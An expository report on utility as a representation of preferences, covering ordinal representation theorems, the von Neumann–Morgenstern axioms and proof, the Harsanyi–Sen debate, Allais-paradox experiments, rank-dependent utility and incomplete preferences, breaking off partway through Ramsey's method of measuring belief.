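# Utility as a Representation of Preferences: Representation Theorems and Revealed Preference

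## What preference, choice and utility mean

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might choose, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. For most of the nineteenth century, economists used "utility" to mean roughly an amount of satisfaction, but many later economists hold that the numbers only summarise a ranking. They base this view on representation theorems, which show that an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, if and only if a function of a stated form can reproduce them. The most famous, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, concerns choices among gambles. The theorems for choice without risk are simpler, and they show how numbers can represent a ranking and that those numbers may contain no information beyond it.

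### Preference relations

Ana eats at a canteen that serves curry, soup, sandwiches and salad. She likes the curry best and the salad least, and she doesn't mind which of the other two she gets. Her preference relation is the ranking that determines, for any two dishes, whether one is at least as good for her as the other. Theorists write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B". If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, Ana strictly prefers A (A ≻ B). If both hold, she is indifferent (A ~ B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, so "curry is good" does not express a preference because it makes no comparison, and "curry is better than soup" does not express one unless it is a particular person's ranking.

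Two properties of preference relations matter throughout this report. A relation is complete if, for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. It is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. Ana's ranking of four dishes has both properties, but a person's preferences may lack either one.

Completeness looks doubtful when the options differ enough in kind. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. More reflection might settle the matter, or she might be able to settle it in several ways, none better founded than the others. In the hardest cases, she has no common basis for comparing the two. These cases differ from indifference. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, imagines someone who thinks $1,000 is about the right sum for a project and likes other sums less the further they are from it. She prefers $955 to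 $950 but has no sure preference between either of them and $1,080. If she were indifferent between $950 and $1,080, she should prefer $955 to $1,080, but she has no sure preference there either.

Transitivity also has difficult cases. In one example, 1,000 cups of coffee stand in a row, the first without sugar and each later one with a single grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who dislikes sugar may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet clearly prefer the first to the last. The usual reply, known as the money pump argument, is that such preferences would cost her money. If she will swap any cup for one she finds no worse, a dealer can lead her step by step from the first cup to the last, then charge her to return to the first. The argument has some force, but it assumes that she keeps trading regardless of what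 she has already paid, and a drinker who sees where the swaps lead might refuse the first one. Others defend transitivity as part of what "preference" means. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared it with length: if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what it meant to measure length with a number.

### Putting numbers on a ranking

A utility function u represents Ana's preferences if, for every pair of dishes, u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Building one takes no knowledge of how much she enjoys her lunch. Give each dish the number of dishes that rank no higher than it does, counting the dish itself:

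- curry: 4
- soup: 3
- sandwich: 3
- salad: 1

The recipe works for any finite set with a complete and transitive ranking. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count is no smaller than B's. If the preference is strict, A's count also includes A itself, which B's does not, so A's count is larger. Completeness ensures that every pair falls under one of these cases. Conversely, a ranking that lacks either property cannot have a utility function, because "greater than or equal to" is complete and transitive among numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states that, on a finite set, a utility function exists if and only if the preference relation is complete and transitive.

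That is a small representation theorem. The numbers 100, 7, 7 and −2 would represent Ana's preferences over the dishes equally well, since they put the dishes in the same order. Utility of this kind is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters, so any strictly increasing transformation of it represents the same preferences.

### From pleasure to an index

Utility originally meant more than a representation of preferences. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, used the word for a thing's tendency to produce pleasure or prevent pain. A century later the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment. On this view, people prefer one thing to another because it gives them more pleasure. Hicks and Allen (1934) recalled in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part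 I* that Edgeworth and most of his contemporaries took utility to be a quantity "which would be measurable if we had enough facts".

Irving Fisher had begun to undermine this in 1892, when he pointed out that to explain market equilibrium, economists need to know only which small exchanges would leave a buyer equally well off. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto took the decisive step around 1900. He showed that a utility function determines a person's whole scale of preferences, but that many functions fit the same scale. Any index will do if it gives the same number to bundles of goods that the person finds equally good and a higher number to a bundle she likes better. Hicks and Allen, for example, number five successive positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and nothing in the person's conduct could favour one series over the other.

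Pareto left much of the rebuilding of utility theory undone, and Hicks and Allen took it on. Economists had relied on diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. But whether marginal utility diminishes depends on the numbers chosen to represent a person's preferences, since two indices can rank the same options identically while one rises in equal steps and the other in growing steps. Hicks and Allen replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, the quantity of one good that would just make up for the loss of a small unit of another. For two goods in quantities x and y, this is the ratio of their marginal utilities, (∂u/∂x)/(∂u/∂y). If an increasing function f turns u into f(u), both marginal utilities are multiplied by f′(u), which cancels, so the rate is the same whichever index the economist picks.

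Edgeworth and Pareto called two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if more of one lowers it. If u = xy, the marginal utility of the first good is y, which increases with the amount of the second, so the goods are complementary. The logarithm of u ranks all bundles in the same order, but the marginal utility is then 1/x, which doesn't depend on the second good, so the goods are neither complementary nor competitive. The function −1/u also gives the same ranking, but the marginal utility is then 1/(x²y), which falls as y rises, so the goods are competitive. Because the same preferences fit all three descriptions, economists had to abandon the definition.

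The usual history describes a period of measurable utility, from about 1870 to 1910, followed by a turn to ordinal utility that Pareto began and Hicks completed in 1939. The historian Ivan Moscati doubts that the division was so neat. Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists* reports his argument that, on the classical understanding, measuring a thing meant finding its numerical ratio to something else. This is a stricter requirement than economists now apply when they call a utility "cardinal", meaning that its differences carry information. The early writers may therefore fit neither modern label. Still, by the 1930s economists treated preference as the basic notion and derived utility from it.

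### When there are too many options to count

Counting breaks down when the options are infinite in number, since infinitely many may rank below each of two unequal options. If someone can at least list them one by one, a different recipe works. In Fishburn's version, the first option on the list gets 0. The m-th gets m if it beats everything before it and −m if it loses to everything before it. If it falls between two earlier options, it gets a fraction between their numbers, and there is always one to be had. (Options between which the agent is indifferent share a number.)

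There are more possible amounts of a good between one litre and two than the whole numbers can label, and with that many alternatives, completeness and transitivity are no longer enough to guarantee a utility function. Suppose a man choosing between bundles of water and wine prefers any bundle with more water, however small the difference, and compares the wine only when the water is equal. His preferences are called lexicographic because they rank bundles as a dictionary ranks words. They are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them.

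Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*. Suppose a utility function u exists. For every amount of water a, the bundle with two litres of wine is preferred to the bundle with one, so u(a, 2) > u(a, 1), and these two numbers are the ends of an interval. For any larger amount of water b, u(b, 1) > u(a, 2), so the interval for b lies wholly above the interval for a, and no two intervals overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as amounts of water. That is impossible, because the real numbers, unlike the fractions, cannot be listed.

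The man's preferences are consistent, but the real numbers can't represent them when both goods vary continuously. If water came only in whole bottles, and wine in any amount up to one litre, the number of bottles plus half the litres of wine would represent his ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences cites lexicographic preferences as showing that a complete and transitive ranking of a finite set can lack a utility function. This is a mistake, because the utility of each option in a finite set can be the number of options ranked below it.

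In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu found a condition, continuity, that rules out such cases. Preferences are continuous if small changes in the options cannot suddenly reverse them. Formally, if each bundle in one sequence is at least as good as the corresponding bundle in another, and both sequences converge, then the first limit is at least as good as the second. Debreu proved that, for bundles of goods whose amounts can vary continuously, every complete, transitive and continuous preference relation has a continuous utility function. The lexicographic drinker's preferences are not continuous. He prefers a bundle with slightly more than one litre of water and no wine to a bundle with exactly one litre of water and five of wine, however small the surplus of water, but his preference reverses when the surplus reaches zero.

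The proof builds on the listing recipe. Bundles whose quantities are all fractions can be listed, so the recipe can give them numbers. Every other bundle then gets the smallest number that is no lower than the number of any fractional bundle it is at least as good as. Continuity guarantees that there are fractional bundles ranked between any two bundles that are not equally good, which keeps the two bundles' numbers different. Continuity is sufficient for a utility function but not necessary, because some preferences with jumps have utility functions with jumps. Fishburn gives the exact requirement, which is that preferences are complete and transitive and that the ranking contains a listable set of levels with at least one member between any two levels outside the set. He admits that this has no simple intuitive meaning, which is probably why economists tend to assume continuity instead.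 No finite record of choices could show that someone violates continuity, so the assumption is based more on mathematical convenience than on evidence about people.

### What the numbers mean

Representation theorems usually have a second part, a uniqueness result that specifies which other utility functions represent the same preferences. This result determines how much we can infer from the numbers, because a statement about them describes the agent only if it is true for every utility function that represents the agent's preferences.

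Ranks in a race can be renumbered in any way that preserves their order, so they show who came first but not whether the winner was far ahead. Temperature scales allow less freedom. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying by a positive constant and then adding a constant. This preserves comparisons of differences: 43°C is as much hotter than 41°C as 29°C is than 27°C, and the same holds in Fahrenheit. It does not preserve ratios, since 20°C and 10°C are 68°F and 50°F. For length, only the unit can change, so ratios are preserved too, and twelve metres is twice six metres in feet as well.

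Ordinal utility, like a rank, gives only the order of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory uses an example with two pairs of options, with utilities 2 and 4 in the first pair and 0 and 5 in the second. If the two options in each pair are equally likely, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four options unchanged but raises the second pair's average to 5. Averages of ordinal utilities therefore do not show which gamble an agent would or should take. Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained a utility that, like temperature, has meaningful relative differences, but they had to assume preferences among gambles as well. Their utility still does not allow comparisons between people. Two travellers may rank every holiday and every gamble over holidays identically, even though one loves the top choice and the other finds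 it only the least bad.

### Which comes first

These results suggest a view that many economists and decision theorists hold. On this view, a theorist assigns A more utility because the agent prefers it, and the agent does not prefer A because of its utility. Philosophers call a general version of this view constructivism. Realism is the rival view that utilities describe desires that help cause the preferences. The mathematics so far does not settle which view is right. Pareto's argument shows that a person's ranking of goods does not determine the amounts of utility, but such amounts may still exist, and pleasure may still have helped produce the ranking. Fishburn takes preference as a primitive notion and remarks that representing preferences in special ways does not explain what the word means.

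The meaning of "preference" is disputed. On one reading, a preference is a ranking in the agent's mind, a judgement that one option is better than another. On the other, it is a disposition to choose, so someone who prefers curry to soup would take the curry when both are on offer. Hicks and Allen still thought of preferences as mental evaluations. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the mental part and starting from choices. The two readings usually agree, but Ana may rank curry first and still take soup every day because the queue is shorter. The choice of reading also affects the axioms. If preferences are dispositions to choose, completeness is nearly automatic, since someone who has to take one of two things will take one. If they are judgements, Ana may have no preference between the pyramids and the panda, and forcing her to pick one would not create a preference.

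Three further terms connect preference with behaviour over time. A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation, or the probability of each action it might take. A reward function, standard in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error), assigns a number to each experience. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected sum of these numbers, often with later rewards counting for less. A motive is what an agent is trying to bring about, insofar as this explains its behaviour. Ana's policy might be to take soup whenever the curry queue is long, and her motive might be to get back to her desk.

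Can we define an agent's motives from its preferences alone, before choosing a reward function? The order matters because a reward function already contains assumptions about what the agent wants. For example, if we give each of Ana's lunches a fixed value and add these up, we assume that a month's value is the sum of its lunches' values. This assumption fails if she tires of curry by the second week, because the value of another curry then depends on what she has already eaten.

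## Von Neumann and Morgenstern: utility from choices among lotteries

Averages of ordinal utilities depend on which numbers a theorist picks, so they cannot predict how an agent will choose between gambles. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided this problem by starting from preferences among the gambles themselves. They proved that if these preferences satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function whose average is higher for one gamble than for another exactly when the agent prefers the first.

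The idea of averaging utilities was two centuries old when von Neumann and Morgenstern took it up. Lara Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* traces it to a gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on. The gamble's average payout is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play it. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that each extra dollar brings less satisfaction than the last, and that people should maximize average satisfaction, not average money. He assumed that satisfaction is a quantity and that averaging is the right way to deal with risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived both the quantity and the averaging from preferences.

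### The four axioms

A lottery is a set of outcomes with given probabilities, such as a 30% chance of coffee and a 70% chance of water. Its prizes may themselves be lotteries. If A and C are lotteries, the mixture pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The axioms apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
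- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. For any p above 0 and below 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a p such that B ~ pA + (1 − p)C.

Continuity rules out prizes that are infinitely better or worse than others. Many people think they would not accept any risk of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death.

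The argument for independence is that a lottery yields only one of its prizes. Having wine may lead Ana to prefer cheese to cake, because she can have wine and cheese together. But suppose she picks cheese or cake before a coin toss, and gets her pick on heads and wine on tails. She will never have the wine with her pick, so it seems the wine should not affect her choice.

The axiom needs the words "exactly when". Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* states only that if A ≽ B, the mixtures rank the same way, which is too weak. An optimist who cares only about whether she has any chance of coffee, however small, satisfies this one-way version and the other three axioms. But no average of utilities can represent her preferences, since she thinks a 1% chance of coffee is as good as a certainty. The two-way version excludes her because she prefers coffee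 to water, yet is indifferent once each is mixed with an even chance of coffee.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities: EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, so any other function that represents the preferences in this way equals au + b for some constants a > 0 and b.

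The proof doubles as a way of measuring u. If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, they can all have the same number. Otherwise:

1. Give the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0.
2. For every other outcome x, find the break-even probability, at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery with that chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Continuity guarantees that there is one. Independence implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is always better, so there is only one. This is u(x).
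3. Take any lottery L and replace each of its outcomes with the lottery found for it in step 2. By independence, each replacement leaves the agent indifferent.
4. Only the best and worst outcomes now remain. Multiplying through the stages, the overall chance of the best is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), which is EU(L).

Every lottery is therefore as good as some chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. Since a higher chance is better, the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Conversely, an agent who maximizes expected utility satisfies independence. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, so mixing the same proportion of C into two lotteries cannot change which one the agent prefers.

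Step 4 also relies on the assumption that the agent cares only about the overall probabilities, not the number of stages. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* lists this assumption as an addition to the axioms, while other presentations build it into the definition of a lottery. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw would violate it.

The uniqueness clause also follows from the break-even probabilities. Suppose another function v represents the same preferences. The agent is indifferent between x and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability u(x) and the worst otherwise, so v(x) must equal u(x)v(best) + (1 − u(x))v(worst). This is u(x) multiplied by the constant v(best) − v(worst), plus the constant v(worst).

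### Coffee, tea and water

Ana likes coffee best and water least, so coffee gets a utility of 1 and water gets 0. She says a cup of tea is exactly as good as a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water, so tea gets 0.7.

Now a vending machine offers her two buttons. One gives coffee with probability 0.2, tea with probability 0.5 and water with probability 0.3. The other gives coffee with probability 0.6 and water otherwise. The first has an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55 and the second 0.6, so Ana should press the second. Tea is worth as much to her as a 70% chance of coffee, so a 50% chance of tea is worth as much as a 35% chance of coffee. Adding the first button's 20% chance of coffee makes that button as good as a 55% chance of coffee.

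If Ana prefers the first button, or is indifferent, the representation is wrong. Either she violates an axiom, she misjudged her break-even point, or her tastes have changed since she gave it. An ordinal utility function could not fail this way, because it implies nothing about how she ranks lotteries. In this case, her single answer about tea commits her to a ranking of every lottery over the three drinks.

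As with temperature, only the relative sizes of differences are meaningful. Assigning 5 to coffee, 1 to water and 3.8 to tea would give the same predictions. Tea's number is then 76% of coffee's, but the step from water to tea is still 70% of the step from water to coffee.

### What the numbers mix together

Even that statement is about gambles. One person might answer 0.7 because she finds tea nearly as pleasant as coffee and is not bothered by risk. Another might find tea only halfway between water and coffee, but hate ending up with water so much that she needs a 70% chance of coffee before she will give up a guaranteed cup of tea. The theorem assigns both people the same utility function. Bernoulli would have attributed risk aversion entirely to the value of the outcomes, but the theorem does not show how much of it comes from that value and how much from a dislike of risk itself.

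We also cannot compare the numbers between people. Suppose Ben also ranks coffee, tea and water in that order, but puts tea at 0.4. One coffee and one tea are left. If Ben gets the coffee and Ana the tea, their utilities add up to 1.7. The other way round, they add up to 1.4, so it seems that Ben should have the coffee. But we can multiply all of Ana's utilities by ten and they will still represent the same preferences. The totals are then 8 if Ben gets the coffee and 10.4 if Ana does, so now it seems that Ana should have it.

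### Do they measure wellbeing?

The economist John Harsanyi hoped to use these utilities to derive utilitarianism, the view that the best state of affairs is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. His Aggregation Theorem of 1955 assumes that the axioms hold both for the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person and for the ranking by how good they are overall. It also assumes that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Harsanyi proved that a sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, on suitably chosen scales, then represents the overall ranking.

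Amartya Sen objected that a sum of these utilities need not be a sum of wellbeing. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her wellbeing. Raising someone's wellbeing from 0 to 1 then adds as much to the total as raising someone else's from 9 to 16. A rule that counts one unit of wellbeing for the worst-off person as equal to seven for a better-off one is not utilitarian, but it fits Harsanyi's theorem. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* reproduces an exchange between the two. Sen granted that the utilities help to predict choices under uncertainty but denied any "obligation" to use them whenever one talks about welfare. Harsanyi called refusing to use them for welfare a "camouflage operation".

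John Weymark made Sen's objection precise. An increasing transformation of expected utility represents the same preferences, although it may no longer be an average, and the axioms alone give no reason to treat the version that is an average as a measure of wellbeing. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that a proposal by John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he did not think it justified Harsanyi's interpretation on normative grounds.

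Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "wellbeing" had a precise enough meaning for Sen's objection to work. She argues that before the 1940s, nothing settled which of several scales utilitarians meant when they called one gain in wellbeing twice as large as another, so Harsanyi was free to pick the scale derived from preferences among lotteries, and the dispute is largely about words. She accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum because the individual scales cannot be compared.

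Her defence is plausible for small differences between pleasures, which few people could put a number on without thinking of gambles or trade-offs. It is weaker if realists are right that there are facts about how much someone gains from an outcome, regardless of what risks they would take for it. In that case Sen's question is a real one, and we cannot answer it from preferences among lotteries.

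### Allais's two choices

The French economist Maurice Allais challenged the theory in 1953 with a pair of choices. In the first, option A gives 100 million francs for certain, and option B gives a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, option C gives an 11% chance of 100 million and option D gives a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people prefer A to B because they don't want to risk losing a certain fortune, but prefer D to C because 10% and 11% seem much the same.

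No utility function fits both preferences. If A is better than B, then:

u(100m) > 0.10u(500m) + 0.89u(100m) + 0.01u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(100m) from both sides leaves 0.11u(100m) > 0.10u(500m) + 0.01u(0). If D is better than C, then:

0.10u(500m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100m) + 0.89u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(0) gives 0.10u(500m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100m), which contradicts the first result. These preferences violate the independence axiom, which requires the same preference in both choices. In each choice, the options differ only in 11 cases out of 100, where one gives 100 million for certain and the other gives a 10/11 chance of 500 million. In the other 89 cases, both options yield 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

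According to Mongin (2017), Allais had a normative argument in mind, and decision theorists generally began treating his example as an empirical refutation only in the late 1970s. Its record as an empirical refutation is mixed. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox fragile. Their data include experiments by John Conlisk, who presented the same imaginary millions either in the standard way or as a draw in several stages. They also include experiments by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, who tested members of the Dutch public with imaginary millions and with small real sums, and by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, who used small real sums.

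| Experiment | Top prize (2010 dollars) | Consistent with expected utility | Allais pattern (A and D) | Reverse pattern (B and C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, standard form | 8.8 million, imaginary | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, in stages | 8.8 million, imaginary | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Huck and Müller | 5.7 million, imaginary | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| Huck and Müller | 28, real | 74% | 19% | 7% |
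| Baillon and colleagues, one of four tests | 23, real | 41% | 3% | 56% |

Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the Allais pattern is more common when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when each option appears as a single list of probabilities. The pattern tends to reverse when the riskier option takes probability from the middle prize and splits it equally between the top prize and nothing. The reverse pattern also violates independence, so the experiments cast more doubt on Allais's account of how people depart from the axiom than on his claim that they do.

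In a related experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of subjects preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the experimenters divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. Independence requires the same preference in both cases. In 2024, Christina McGranaghan and colleagues pointed out that random errors could produce part of such a shift. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so if errors stay the same size, more people will mistakenly choose the option with lower expected utility. When the researchers asked people to put values on lotteries rather than choose between them, they found no systematic effect.

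Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that errors of this kind can pull a majority towards 50% but not past it. They therefore count only cases in which the majority switches sides. By this standard, 41% of 143 earlier studies show the effect and 7% show the reverse, compared with 10% for each in the experiments by McGranaghan's team. The choice of prizes may explain much of the gap. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated an agent who violates independence, the violation showed up in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The violations are real, then, but experimenters have to look for them where the two options are nearly equal in value.

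### Are the choices mistakes?

The statistician Leonard Savage made Allais's choices when Allais put the problem to him. On reflection he changed his mind and said he had corrected an error. If most people would do the same, independence could still describe the preferences they have after thinking it over.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 subjects, most of them students. They first offered to use various rules to choose on the subjects' behalf. Most subjects (83%) accepted independence, while only 14% accepted a rule that did the opposite. Yet 75% of those who accepted independence later violated it in their own choices among lotteries. When the researchers pointed out the conflicts, subjects changed their choices to fit the rule, as Savage had, in 34% of cases and gave up the rule in 16%. In 47% they left the conflict as it was, perhaps because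 they were tired of revising or did not follow the explanation.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and got a different result. They left out the absurd rules, which may have made the sensible ones look better by contrast, and let subjects revise all their choices, not just the inconsistent ones. Across four axioms, nearly 70% of the clear-cut violations were intentional, meaning that the subject kept violating the axiom and in the end did not want to follow it. One of the four, branch independence, forbids what Allais's subjects do, which is to change their preference when a prize common to both lotteries is swapped for another. But the researchers picked lotteries that gave people a reason to violate the axioms, such as avoiding regret, and a display that made the reason easy to see. The two studies together suggest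 that many people have no settled view of independence, and that their judgment depends on whether they see it as a general rule or in a case that gives them a reason to violate it.

Another defence is that Allais misdescribed the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune may be worse than simply getting nothing. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that choices of Allais's kind satisfy independence if outcomes include what the agent would have received had she chosen differently. But if theorists can redescribe outcomes freely, they can reconcile almost any choice with the axiom.

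### Theories without independence

A third response is to give up the axiom. In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed what is now called rank-dependent utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak later defended a theory of the same form as an account of rational choice, which, as Lopez-Wild notes, adds the agent's attitude to risk to the usual ingredients. List a lottery's outcomes from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The value of the lottery is:

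u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent is sure of at least the worst outcome, and each possible improvement on it is weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting that improvement. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and if r(p) = p for every p, the formula reduces to expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives uncertain improvements less weight than expected utility does.

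This agent can make Allais's choices. Let the utilities of nothing, 100 million and 500 million be 0, 1 and 2. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so she prefers A. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02, so she prefers D. Reducing the chance of 100 million from 100% to 99% lowers a lottery's value by 0.0199, whereas reducing it from 11% to 10% lowers the value by only 0.0021.

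Quiggin's formula can equally describe people who distort probabilities, but Buchak's agent judges probabilities correctly, and r expresses how much she cares about the worst possible outcome compared with the best. This separates her attitude to risk from how much she values each outcome, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities combine. If Ana has r(p) = p² and finds tea as good as a 70% chance of coffee, tea's utility is 0.49 instead of 0.7. One break-even probability no longer determines a utility, so the theorist needs further preferences to work out r and u together.

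Allais's subjects may not be responding to certainty itself. Experiments by Stecher and two co-authors (2020) gave weak evidence at best for a special attraction to certainty, but supported an aversion to receiving nothing. Option B introduces a chance of receiving nothing, while C and D both already include one. An aversion to any chance of nothing would also violate independence, but a smooth function such as p² would not capture it.

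The main objection to giving up independence concerns choices over time. Suppose Ana faces Allais's first problem in two steps. A draw gives her 100 million in 89 cases out of 100, and in the other 11 she chooses between 100 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of 500 million. With the utilities above, she would like to commit beforehand to the certain sum. But if she reaches the choice and considers only what is still possible, the gamble is worth 2 × (10/11)², about 1.65, against 1 for the certain sum, so she abandons her plan. She might pay beforehand to prevent herself from doing so. Defenders of giving up independence can reply that she should keep to the plan, because the risks she has already run are part of what she was choosing. That reply is coherent, but it means her preferences at any moment depend on possibilities that no longer exist.

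For some purposes the difference between the theories is small. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, consider a rank-dependent agent, based on estimates from earlier experiments, who shows Kahneman and Tversky's effect. The effect would disappear if her 25% chance of the smaller prize became 27%. They also consider agents who break the rule for combining stages in the proof above, but by less than ε in the chance of the best outcome. They prove that, on a scale from 0 to 1, an expected utility function comes within (n − 1)ε of a function that represents such an agent's actual preferences about lotteries with n outcomes. That may be close enough for an economist predicting ordinary choices, but it does not help to settle whether Allais's preferences are rational.

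### Utility without completeness

Ana may not have a break-even probability for tea. Perhaps she prefers tea to a 60% chance of coffee and prefers an 80% chance of coffee to tea, but has no preference in between. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann kept transitivity, independence and a weak form of continuity, and showed that a utility function still exists. If the agent strictly prefers A to B, then A has the higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, the two are equal. But the converse no longer holds. If tea has a utility of 0.7, the function matches all of Ana's preferences, but it gives tea and a 70% chance of coffee the same value, so the numbers alone don't distinguish her lack of a preference from indifference.

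In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok recovered a full representation by using a set of utility functions. They proved that, with a stronger form of continuity, there is a set such that A ≽ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every function in the set. Ana's set contains all the functions that put coffee at 1, water at 0 and tea somewhere from 0.6 to 0.8. An even chance of tea or water is then worth between 0.3 and 0.4. Ana prefers this gamble to a 25% chance of coffee, prefers a 45% chance of coffee to the gamble, and has no preference between the gamble and a 35% chance of coffee.

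Each function in the set is one way of filling the gaps in Ana's preferences without violating the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most decision theorists require only that a rational agent's preferences can be completed in this way. On this view, the theorem still applies to agents who cannot compare everything, but it makes fewer predictions about them. If the machine offers Ana a choice between an even chance of tea or water and a 35% chance of coffee, she will have to press one of the buttons, and her set of utility functions does not determine which.

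## Savage: probability and utility from one preference ordering

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have stated probabilities, but most choices do not. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has to judge the weather herself, and even if she has good records for the region, she must decide whether they apply that day. Her choice depends both on how likely she thinks a storm is and on how much she would mind one, so a theorist who sees only the choice has two unknowns to work out. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage proved that preferences satisfying seven postulates determine both a probability for every event and, up to the choice of scale, a utility for every outcome. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a way to do this in 1926.

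### Ramsey's even chance

Ramsey wanted to measure how strongly people believe things. He didn't think that strength of belief was a feeling, because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted", and he proposed to measure it by how far people would act on the belief. He left the details unfinished, since he thought that completing them would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, reconstructs the method in four steps:

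1. Find an even chance. Take a proposition that doesn't matter to Ana in itself, such as that the next car to pass has an even number plate. Offer her coffee if it is true and water if it is false, or the other way round. She prefers coffee, so if she is indifferent between the two offers, she must think the proposition is as likely to be true as false.
2. Compare differences in value. If Ana prefers "A if the plate is even, D if it is odd" to "B if it is even, C if it is odd", then u(A) + u(D) is greater than u(B) + u(C). A therefore exceeds B by more than C exceeds D.
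3. Build a scale. Give coffee 1 and water 0. Anything as good as an even chance of coffee or water gets 0.5, anything as good as an even chance of coffee or that middle option gets 0.75, and so on until the scale is fine enough to measure everything else.
4. Work out her beliefs. Find an outcome z that is exactly as good as "x if it rains, y if it doesn't". Her probability of rain is then (u(z) − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)). If a glass of juice has a utility of 0.3, and Ana finds it exactly as good as coffee if it rains and water if it doesn't, her probability of rain is 0.3.

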